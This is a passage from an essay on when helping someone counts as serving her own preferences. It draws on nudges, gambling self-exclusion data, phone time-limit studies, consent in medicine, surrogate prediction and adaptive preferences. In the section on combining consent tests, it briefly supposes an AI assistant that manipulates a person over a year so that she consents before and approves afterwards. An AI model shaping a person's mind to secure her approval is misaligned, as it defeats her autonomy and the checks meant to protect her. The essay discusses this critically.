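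They also see a more modest use for consistent preferences. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient may have only the patient's contradictory answers from an earlier survey. The doctor can revise these into a consistent set, as long as nobody claims that the patient held those preferences all along. Similarly, an AI assistant might need a consistent model of the smoker to plan at all, but it shouldn't treat her as mistaken whenever she departs from the model.

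### Dropping "as judged by themselves"

The philosopher Daniel Hausman once defended preference purification, but in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) he concedes that Infante and colleagues were right about the inner agent, and proposes keeping the nudges without it. His example is a nearly diabetic friend who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party, knowing what is in it, and regrets it the next morning. Hausman doesn't assume that the regret expresses her true self. She might really be someone who loves food and hasn't shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

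He still thinks the second helping was a mistake, because that much mousse is usually bad for people like her. He thinks a few such rules of thumb are enough to justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria: fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no important general advantage over fruit. These rules wouldn't justify banning mousse, because they don't hold for everyone. A nudge still lets people take the mousse if they want it.

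This is care openly defined by the benefactor. It seems a sensible way to run a cafeteria, and it doesn't require claiming that customers secretly wanted the fruit. But it is safe mostly because nudges are weak and people can ignore them. An assistant that chose most of what a person saw and heard would influence her far more than a food counter does, even if it never forbade her anything.

### What people say about themselves

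If most people resembled Ted, a helper could usually side with the desire they endorse and ignore the harder cases. Sugden guessed that people seldom describe their own behaviour as a failure of self-control. To test this, Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether they had "any issue of self-control". Seventy percent agreed (55% somewhat and 15% strongly), and 22% disagreed.

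Sugden objected that the question covered every area of life and any issue "large or small", so people could easily agree, and that it began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which nudges respondents to agree. Both objections seem right. The 15% who strongly agreed are probably a better guide to how many people feel a serious conflict, but they didn't say whether they wanted help with it.

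Sugden's own guess rests on a thought experiment. Jane is overweight and knows what dieticians recommend, but she usually has the cake. Sugden suggests she might say that she can't resist it, but she might also say that she doesn't much want to live to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, that her friends eat just as badly, or that the experts will probably change their minds. Only by giving the first reason would she admit to acting against her own judgment. An observer may think the others are excuses, but then it is the observer, not Jane, who says she is making a mistake. Sugden had no data on how often people give each reason, and he later acknowledged that he hadn't explored the evidence.

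Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in six countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy, approve of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden replies that people may think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. Researchers have tried to test this by describing the same policy as affecting either "people" or "you", but their results conflict. The majorities are good evidence of political support, but weak evidence of how many people want help against their own impulses.

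### Locking oneself out

Sugden suggested that a better test is to count how many people use a tool explicitly meant to restrain them. He cites a British betting firm that gave its 2.7 million online customers a "panic button" to lock their own accounts temporarily. Customers used it about 3,000 times a week. Even if each use was by a different customer, fewer than 6% of customers would use it in a year.

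Britain also has a national scheme, Gamstop, which lets people bar themselves from online gambling. Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people are currently barred, more than half of them for the maximum of five years. The table gives figures from the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, for the year to December 2024. They cover people who had gambled in the past 12 months and show how many knew about such tools and how many had used them.

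| Tool | Had heard of it | Had used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding oneself from gambling sites, premises or products | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| Limits on spending, losses or deposits | 52.0% | 4.7% |
| Reminders, time limits or time-outs | 39.3% | 2.2% |

These figures probably understate the demand, so they support Sugden less than they appear to. Most gamblers hadn't heard of self-exclusion, so they had no chance to want it, and anyone who had stayed away from gambling for the whole year wouldn't be in the survey. Another Gambling Commission survey, of online gamblers, found that 17% had used financial limits in the past 12 months. Many gamblers also have no conflict to resolve, because they bet small amounts and enjoy it.

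Gamstop finds that registrations fall while England are playing in a major football tournament and rise afterwards, especially on the next working day. This pattern fits the idea that people decide to stop gambling once the urge to bet has passed, as the smoker does on Sunday mornings, though some people may be too busy watching the match to register.

ACMA's *BetStop* (2026), an Australian regulator's report on a similar register, counts 65,430 people who had signed up since August 2023. By June 2026, 25,270 of them had either completed their exclusion or cancelled it early. The figures don't separate these two groups, and even separate figures couldn't show whether someone who cancelled had given in to temptation or had decided on reflection that the exclusion was unnecessary.

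### An experiment with social media

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people a self-binding tool and measured what they did with it. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a 12-week study in 2020, and their results cover 1,933 participants. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

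The researchers randomly gave 60% of participants the ability to set daily time limits for any app on their phone. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, and a new limit took effect the next day. When people reached a limit, most could override it, either immediately or after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, but some could not. People who had the tool spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the six kinds of app than people without it, and the effect faded only slightly over the 12 weeks. About half of the time saved went to other apps.

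The study measured in several ways whether people wanted this kind of help, and the answers were very different.

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Moderately or very interested in time limits, when asked at the start | 23% |
| Said they used their phone too much | More than half |
| Set a limit tight enough to cut their earlier use | 89% of those with the tool |
| Still had such a limit in the last three weeks | 78% of those with the tool |
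| Would give up money to keep the tool for three weeks | 58% of those with the tool |

At the start, 34% said they were not at all interested in limits. Only 11% of those with the tool never set a binding limit, so roughly a quarter of them must have said they weren't interested and then set one anyway. They may have found that they liked the limits. But the survey had also asked them what their ideal use would be and encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, say that the tool would probably have had a smaller effect without this guidance, and that people rarely use the similar tools already built into their phones. So wanting help against one's impulses can depend on context, much as Mary's preference for a health plan did.

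The guidance can't be the whole explanation, though. Most people still had binding limits in the final period, which began more than three weeks after the last survey. On average, they would also have given up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool. People without the tool underestimated their future use by only about 4%, which suggests that most of them knew roughly how they would behave. These participants had chosen to join a study of phone use during the pandemic, so they may not be typical. Even so, acknowledged self-control problems seem to be much more common with phones than Sugden guessed they were with diet.

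Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on these apps, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes because the model includes habit, meaning that using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. They found evidence of habit in another part of the experiment, where they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour of use they cut. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less for the three weeks after they ended, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. The estimated effect of self-control problems varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of people to over 100 minutes for 13%.

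The 31% figure depends on always giving people's earlier choices priority over their later ones, because the model defines a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen to in advance. By this definition, someone who regularly plans to spend half an hour on Instagram but stays for an hour has a self-control problem, even if they thoroughly enjoy it. Participants' later answers partly support giving the earlier choice priority. Those with limits reported fewer signs of addiction and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use, and they were more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. However, their overall well-being hardly changed.

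People also often overrode their own limits. Across all apps, the limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because of the overrides. The data can't distinguish lapses from overrides made for good reasons.

A delay can help without anyone deciding this. Allcott and colleagues suggest that if temptation fades quickly, a person who has to wait a few minutes will choose more like they would have in advance, and someone who really needs the app can still use it. The smoker could likewise ask her assistant to hold each order for 20 minutes and then place it if she still wanted the cigarettes. The assistant wouldn't need a model of her ideal self, but she would have to decide how long it should wait, and she would probably choose a longer wait on Sunday morning than on Tuesday night.

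## Consent given before, after or only hypothetically

If the smoker asks her assistant on Sunday to hold her cigarette orders for 20 minutes, she may curse it on Tuesday night, but she agreed to the wait. Consent looks like a good test of whether help is on someone's own terms, because nobody else can give it for them. But people often can't answer when the helper has to act, or they say no. The helper can then appeal to *hypothetical consent* (the person would agree if asked under better conditions), *prior consent* (they agreed beforehand) or *subsequent consent* (they will agree afterwards). Doctors have relied on all three for decades, so there is some evidence about how each works in practice.

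### What an unconscious patient would say

An unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need the patient's consent. She can't give it, but most people think the doctors may go ahead, because she would surely say yes if she were awake.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. John Rawls had argued that political principles are fair if people would agree to them under suitable conditions. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract isn't a weaker sort of contract, because it is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. He also sets out another objection, which goes roughly like this:

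1. The doctors may treat the woman because she would consent.
2. She would consent because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about.
3. So the doctors may treat her because of those things, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Although Enoch is a leading critic of idealization in theories of value, he defends hypothetical consent. He thinks an imagined thing can replace a real one if our reason for wanting the real thing also applies to the imagined one. Imaginary water can't replace real water, for example, because it doesn't quench thirst. Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why we want actual consent. Actual consent protects what he calls *nonalienation*, which means that a person's life follows the commitments she identifies with. It also protects *sovereignty*, which means that some decisions are hers to make, whatever she decides.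 He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

Enoch's main cases are two patients who refuse a transfusion and then lose consciousness. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Neither would consent if awake, but Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the anxious man, while treating the believer is still morally troubling. The difference is that she endorses her objection, in roughly Frankfurt's sense, and he is alienated from his. So a helper should ask what each patient would accept under conditions that bring out the commitments they identify with. This also answers the three-step argument. The doctor's reason is that the believer would refuse, which doesn't require accepting her doctrine as a reason for anything. The doctor would have the same reason if she refused because of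 a quite different faith.

Sovereignty is easiest to see in a trivial case. Enoch imagines that his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. His deep commitments have nothing to do with salt, but if he insists and she still refuses, she wrongs him, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

The smoker's order seems to resemble both cases. If she endorses quitting, an order she places during a craving goes against her commitment, but she is awake and asking, and the decision is plausibly hers. Enoch discusses a weak-willed believer who begs for the transfusion when he realizes he may die. Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give it, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to autonomy. He is unsure what they should do if the man is unconscious and they know he would have begged.

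A helper that can ask has even less excuse for relying on a prediction. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent you taking it without asking. Even if you could predict the colleague's answer perfectly, you would still wrong him by taking the book without asking.

### How well relatives predict the answer

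When patients can't decide, most American states tell doctors to ask a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Lawyers and doctors call this standard *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question about what the patient would decide and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Researchers can test only the factual part, and only indirectly.

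Studies of how well surrogates predict a patient's wishes usually give the patient an imaginary scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask whether doctors should restart the patient's heart if it stopped. A relative, acting as the surrogate, separately predicts the answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when the law had appointed them by default, nor were they more accurate when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

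The finding about discussion is surprising, and the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of them, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them much better. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 article on older couples, discussion seems mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so it may increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

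Even 68% can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because many of the questions are easy. In a study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a procedure to remove a clot instead of a drug to dissolve it. Surrogates predicted their answers correctly 87% of the time, but always guessing "no" would have been right 90.5% of the time, because only 19 patients wanted the procedure. Surrogates identified just two of those 19.

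Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a deliberately crude rule of this kind. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The rule used no information about the individual patient except the medical situation. Whatever the surrogates knew about the patient's character and history didn't make them more accurate overall than a rule based on what most Americans want.

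Part of the reason may be that surrogates mix in their own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come more from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept than from misreading the partner's wishes. These surrogates were trying to practise deferential care but seem to have unknowingly practised some benefactor-defined care as well.

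### Machines that predict patients' choices

Since a simple rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as a spouse can, several groups have proposed software to do it. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first version that uses machine learning, with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Their three models predicted whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic facts, another added the sort of data that medical records contain, and the third added what people had said about their preferences. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the partners of people in the same sample.

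Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, want to go further and train a language model on material by or about the individual patient. They were answering critics who thought that guessing a person's wishes from her age and religion fails to respect her, even when the guess is right. When the group published a follow-up, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, in 2026, it had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The group cites a study outside medicine in which a model using interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants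 and an early prototype.

Direct tests of language models on individual choices have been less impressive. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a patient's answers, 64% after ten, and about 70% after 28. In later work, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng's group notes that those patients had fairly similar preferences, which leaves it unclear whether a model can learn how one person's preferences differ from another's.

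*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested something close to that by giving language models 20 of a person's moral choices and having them predict more. The examples hardly helped, although a small conventional model fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time when people had to pick one option. So the examples contained the person's pattern, but the language models failed to use it. GPT-4 is an old model now and newer ones may do much better, but relevant data and a fluent model clearly aren't enough by themselves.

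No experiment can check the most important prediction, which is what a patient would have said before she fell ill. Earp and colleagues explain that a patient who dies can't confirm it, and one who recovers may answer differently because the illness changed her. Anyone testing a model of what the smoker would want after decades of reflection would face the same problem.

Patient preference predictors raise issues besides accuracy. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, have argued that respecting a patient's autonomy also means understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of such software, but a common view among them was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't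 use it because they went by the patient's best interests. Evidently, some surrogates aren't trying to choose what the patient would have consented to.

These tools would be less worrying if they drafted a person's instructions while she could still correct them, a proposal that Earp and colleagues report. If she reads the draft, corrects any errors and signs it, the prediction becomes prior consent.

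### Binding oneself before a crisis

Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begged for release. Some people with severe episodic mental illness make similar arrangements, which psychiatrists call Ulysses contracts or *self-binding directives*. While well, a person agrees to hospital admission or treatment in a future crisis, even if she refuses it then. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she writes the directive with a member of her treatment team, and that she can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) notes that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

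Many of the people who might use self-binding directives approve of them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* analysed written answers from 565 people in an online survey in the UK, of whom 82% endorsed the idea, 12% rejected it and 7% were ambivalent. The great majority of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Some of those against thought that their thinking when unwell was valid, or that the directives could violate their human rights. People who write comments in such a survey may not be typical, and approving of directives in general is easier than signing one. But these respondents knew from experience what a crisis is like, whereas few people have experienced most of the futures they plan for.

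Their reason for approving also limits the result, because they want others to overrule them when illness has distorted their judgment, not whenever they disagree with their earlier plan. Clinicians have trouble telling the two cases apart. A directive is meant to take effect early, when the person may still be able to decide for herself, and according to the UK paper, the main worry about directives is how to be sure that she no longer can. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that such contracts are usually meant to apply even though the patient is probably still legally competent. The smoker is surely competent on Tuesday night, so an assistant that refuses her order because of what she said on Sunday is enforcing one competent decision against another.

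### Margo

Ronald Dworkin, who had dismissed hypothetical contracts, gave great weight to decisions people had actually made in advance. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She opened her mystery novels at random pages, enjoyed simple food and painting, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a directive years earlier saying that if she developed dementia, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. She might now have pneumonia, for example, that antibiotics would probably cure.

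Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. On his view, Margo still has critical interests even though she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, and only her earlier self was able to judge what would make it good. He therefore thought that letting her die would respect her autonomy, even though she is content and has expressed no wish to die.

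The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this gives advance directives too much authority. People who sign them may know little about dementia and may expect it to be worse than it is. Margo can't reconsider, as a competent patient could when the time came. Many people also live day by day and don't think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end, so it is doubtful that critical interests should always come first. Dresser would give priority to Margo's present interests.

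Dworkin and Dresser can both claim to be helping Margo on her own terms. Dworkin relies on something close to a reflective preference, while Dresser relies on what Margo evidently enjoys now and on a judgment that people with such enjoyments benefit from living. Evidence about whether preferences last slightly supports Dresser. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same over time, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. So an old directive may not even record what its author thought in her last competent year.

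Margo's case seems to me importantly different from bipolar disorder. Someone with bipolar disorder who has signed a self-binding directive recovers, looks back on how it worked, and can revoke or renew it. After two or three episodes, her directive rests on her own experience of having others enforce it. Margo will never recover and be able to say whether she was right. A helper should therefore be much more careful with prior consent to permanent changes, including changes to a person's mind, than with prior consent that covers only a short episode.

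### Being glad afterwards

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. He called this *future-oriented consent*, which depends on what children will come to welcome rather than on what they welcome now. The idea fits Soares's baby well, since most adults are glad that somebody made them grow up.

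The standard objection is that an intervention can itself cause the person to approve of it later, as happened when Alice's assistant soothed her. A parent who indoctrinates a child thoroughly enough will also always get the child's later approval.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that later approval can mislead even without manipulation. She sets aside easy cases, such as a drug that would make her delighted with the disastrous choices it caused, and considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the baby, she will love her child and reasonably be glad the child exists. But waiting would make her life go much better, and her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now, because it depends on a love she doesn't yet have.

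The more relevant case for a helper is one where somebody decides for another person, as when parents must choose whether to give their deaf baby an implant that would allow him to hear. If they decline, he will probably grow into a happy deaf adult, shaped by deaf friends and deaf culture, who wouldn't wish to have become someone else. He will probably also be glad if they accept. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant because she believes deafness limits a life more than it adds, which many deaf people dispute. But her point about approval doesn't depend on that belief. As with the automatic health plans, he would sincerely approve either way, so the parents can't use his approval to decide.

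Comparing how glad he would be under each option doesn't solve this. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. If she had a fifth, she would be passionately glad she did, and if she didn't, she would be mildly glad she had been prudent. The stronger gladness would come from her love for the child, but she still shouldn't have a fifth.

Harman concludes that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is right, but not what makes it right. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A helper can therefore check why someone would be glad. If the smoker will be glad she quit because she can climb the stairs, she can appreciate that reason now. If a helper remakes her character and she is then glad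 to be the person she has become, her gladness is mostly a result of the change.

### Patients who had no choice

Studies of involuntary psychiatric patients come closest to a real test of subsequent consent. Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed such patients in ten European countries. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, 62.6% of those interviewed three months later approved of their admission and 37.4% disapproved. Approval was lower among patients who had received medication by force (57.7%) than among the others (64.6%).

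At three months, the researchers interviewed only 1,353 patients, two thirds of the total. The approval rate would be about 42% if everyone they missed had disapproved, and about 75% if they had all approved. Patients who are angry about their treatment may well avoid the researchers, so the true figure is perhaps below 62.6%, though patients who have recovered and moved on are also hard to reach. About one in nine of those interviewed was still in hospital, where it is awkward to criticize the hospital.

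"Approve" can also cover different attitudes. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of South African patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over one third said they were pleased about it. In a 1999 American study, William Gardner and colleagues found that about half of the patients who had denied needing hospital changed their minds after discharge, but coerced patients didn't become grateful for the experience. A person can accept that an intervention helped her and still think others shouldn't have forced it on her. In Enoch's terms, she may no longer feel alienated from the treatment but still resent the loss of sovereignty.

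When patients are asked also matters. *Utilisation of coercive measures in involuntary patients admitted to two psychiatric hospitals*, which covers the same South African patients, reports that researchers approached them only at discharge, when staff judged them free of symptoms. Patients with good "insight" were more often pleased, but psychiatrists generally count accepting that one is ill and needs treatment as part of insight, so this link is partly built into the measure. Even a hospital that acts in good faith will find a lot of agreement if it asks patients whether it was right only after they have come to agree with it. Resentment can also last. In a Japanese online survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, people whom officials had once committed to hospital took a less favourable view of officials' power to commit people than other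 respondents did.

When the doctors admitted these patients, they could only predict whether the patients would later approve. If the European figure is typical, a doctor who expects every patient to approve will be wrong more than a third of the time. So a helper who relies on subsequent consent is also predicting someone's attitudes, and faces the same difficulties that relatives and software have with such predictions.

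### Using the tests together

| Kind of consent | What it can rule out | How a helper able to shape minds could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical | Treating someone against a commitment she identifies with, when nobody can ask her | Choose the conditions under which its model of her answers, or change her commitments before modelling her |
| Prior | Anything she didn't authorize while she was able to | Influence her before she signs, draft vague terms, and decide for itself when they apply |
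| Subsequent | Help that she goes on resenting | Make her content, and ask only once she is |

Requiring more than one kind of consent often works better than relying on one. The man who ends up watching one film every day approves afterwards, but he never agreed beforehand to end up that way. The woman with bipolar disorder agreed in advance and, if the directive worked, is glad later. When she approves both before and after the crisis, it is reasonable to treat her refusal during it as the exception.

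But two approvals count as separate evidence only if the same influence didn't produce both. An assistant that has spent a year making someone more agreeable can get her consent beforehand and her approval afterwards, and its model of her will predict both correctly, so she would pass every test in the table. The obvious precaution is to record her consent before the assistant has had much influence on her, and to have somebody else ask her afterwards. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* reports that the researchers who recruited patients for a European project of this kind were independent of their care. This independence is harder to arrange for an assistant that a person talks to all day, and nearly impossible if everyone she might consult uses the same one.

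Insisting on all three would also rule out too much. The unconscious woman in the emergency room probably never signed anything about transfusions, and no child agrees beforehand to growing up. When the tests conflict, as they do for Margo, we need another way to decide which should take priority. A person can partly settle this by stating in advance how much a later change of heart should count, although Margo's later self might fairly object to whatever she chose.

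## Preferences adapted to a lack of power

Someone who has never had much may agree to having little, keep agreeing while it lasts and still agree when she looks back, without anyone having manipulated her. She would pass every test of consent, so people who have learned to want little are the hardest case for a helper that relies on what people say they want.

### The fox and the brick kiln

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable against the utilitarian idea that it is right to satisfy people's desires. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet on the utilitarian view, since he doesn't want them, he loses nothing if someone keeps them from him. Elster called preferences of this kind *adaptive*. The book's foreword extends the objection to the extreme case in which people's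 wants adapt to anything at all. Whatever a helper did would then satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them would give the helper no basis for choosing what to do.

The economist Amartya Sen, who was more concerned with poverty, thought that a beggar without hope or a wife used to being dominated may learn to take pleasure in "small mercies" and so seem better off than they are. As *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, this is a common reason for not measuring well-being by happiness.

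*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (Nussbaum, 2001) discusses cases from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men and couldn't be promoted, and she didn't protest because she saw this as the way things were. In a desert area near Mahabubnagar, women with no reliable clean water didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they became much less content and began to demand clean water and electricity from local officials.

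A helper that measured its success by satisfaction would count that programme as a failure, at least at first. Most people would call it a success, but philosophers disagree about what was wrong with the women's earlier contentment.

Elster locates the fault in how a preference forms. The fox stops wanting grapes without deciding to or noticing the change. If he had admitted defeat and deliberately trained himself to enjoy blackberries, he would have done nothing irrational. To apply this to Jayamma, a helper would need to know her history. She resembles the fox if she once hoped for promotion and the hope faded because it was useless, but less so if she never hoped for it, since she wouldn't have given anything up.

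For Nussbaum, an adapted preference is a problem if it reconciles someone to falling below a decent minimum of ten central capabilities. These are things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, being safe from assault and having some control over their political and material surroundings. Other adaptations are harmless, such as a child giving up the wish to fly like a bird. By this test, Jayamma's history matters much less, because her unequal treatment at work is enough to make her acceptance of it a problem. The list is Nussbaum's standard, not Jayamma's, but it covers only opportunities, so someone who has enough food is still free to fast.

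Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combines the two concerns. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing and that a person formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing. Outsiders must also believe that the person might change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions. Khader thinks such a preference justifies starting a conversation with the person. The outsider brings only a vague, minimal idea of flourishing, and the two of them work out what it would mean in that person's life. Khader doesn't think people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. They usually choose sensibly among bad options and fail to seek their own good only in some parts of their lives.

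### Whether the label helps

Critics complain that the idea of adaptive preferences lets comfortable outsiders treat poor women as dupes and ignore what they say. Khader takes this seriously and describes three mistakes that outsiders make:

- They take someone who is making the best of a bad situation to prefer that situation to any other.
- They overlook trade-offs that other people have imposed. A woman may risk catching HIV rather than anger her husband, because she depends on him for money and physical safety.
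- They mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Ann Cudd, reviewing the book, finds these useful but asks why Khader still applies the label to people who are choosing rationally. If a woman is picking the least bad option, the problem is her options, and her preferences may be fine.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers easily explains why poor women are badly off, since they don't get what they prefer. Someone can prefer a better life without actively wanting or pursuing it, and she may choose badly because she lacks information. The women near Mahabubnagar had presumably always preferred healthy children to sick ones. A helper that told them that dirty water makes children sick would serve a preference they already had, just as telling Fred where the diamond was would serve one of his.

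This probably covers a lot of what writers call adaptive preference. It covers Jayamma's case less well, because she knew what the men earned. She seems to have lacked the idea that she was entitled to the same pay, and a helper that gives her this idea does more than correct a factual mistake.

Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, opposes using adaptive preference to explain away disabled people's contentment. To call their contentment adaptive in Nussbaum's or Sen's sense, an outsider must already believe that disability makes a life worse, but their contentment is itself evidence about whether it does. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes defends the view that disability is "in no way a sub-optimal feature", although having one can be a harm in a restricted sense. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*,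 quotes her reply to people who find it obvious that disability is worse, which is that most people in the 1950s found it equally obvious that being gay was worse than being straight.

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He doesn't say whether they are problematic. Suppose one woman accepts low pay because she gave up hoping for more, and another because a preacher convinced her that women deserve less, although better jobs were open to her. If the first woman's preference is a poor guide to her good, the second woman's seems just as poor, even though only the first adapted to a lack of options. People also adapt in ways that nobody regrets, such as coming to love the only town where they could find work.

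Others think we can separate good adaptations from bad ones. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of their reasons without noticing. A clerk who wanted promotion because she wanted respect might come to count being left alone as respect. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, thinks many preferences that other philosophers dismiss are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell which are worth pursuing. That test suits a deferential helper, but Jayamma might well have approved of her own acceptance.

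Begon draws what seems the most useful distinction, between preferences that are an unreliable guide to what is good for someone and preferences that are an unreliable guide to what others owe her. Calling Jayamma's acceptance adaptive in the second sense means only that her employer can't justify paying her less by pointing out that she doesn't mind. It doesn't imply that she is confused or irrational. A helper can therefore support equal pay without claiming to know her mind better than she does, but the helper is then acting on a view about justice that she may not share.

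### People who rate their lives higher than others expect

Research on disability has tested how well outsiders judge other people's contentment. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes interviews that Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger conducted with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported a good or excellent quality of life. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* cites research in which over 80% of physicians treating disabled people thought their patients' quality of life was poor. The two studies covered different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but researchers have found the same gap often enough to name it the *disability paradox*.

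Locked-in syndrome is an extreme case. A stroke or injury, usually in the brainstem, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by moving their eyes. In Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014), *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, 59% of respondents thought being locked in was worse for patients than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state.

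Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, asked patients to rate their own lives from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 patients whose answers were analysed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

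The researchers invited 168 members of a French patients' association. Of these, 91 replied, but 26 of the replies lacked the necessary ratings. The share of those invited who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone without ratings was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the results too positive. For example, patients who left out the ratings had more pain, and patients often relied on a carer to pass on their answers, which may have made it awkward to complain.

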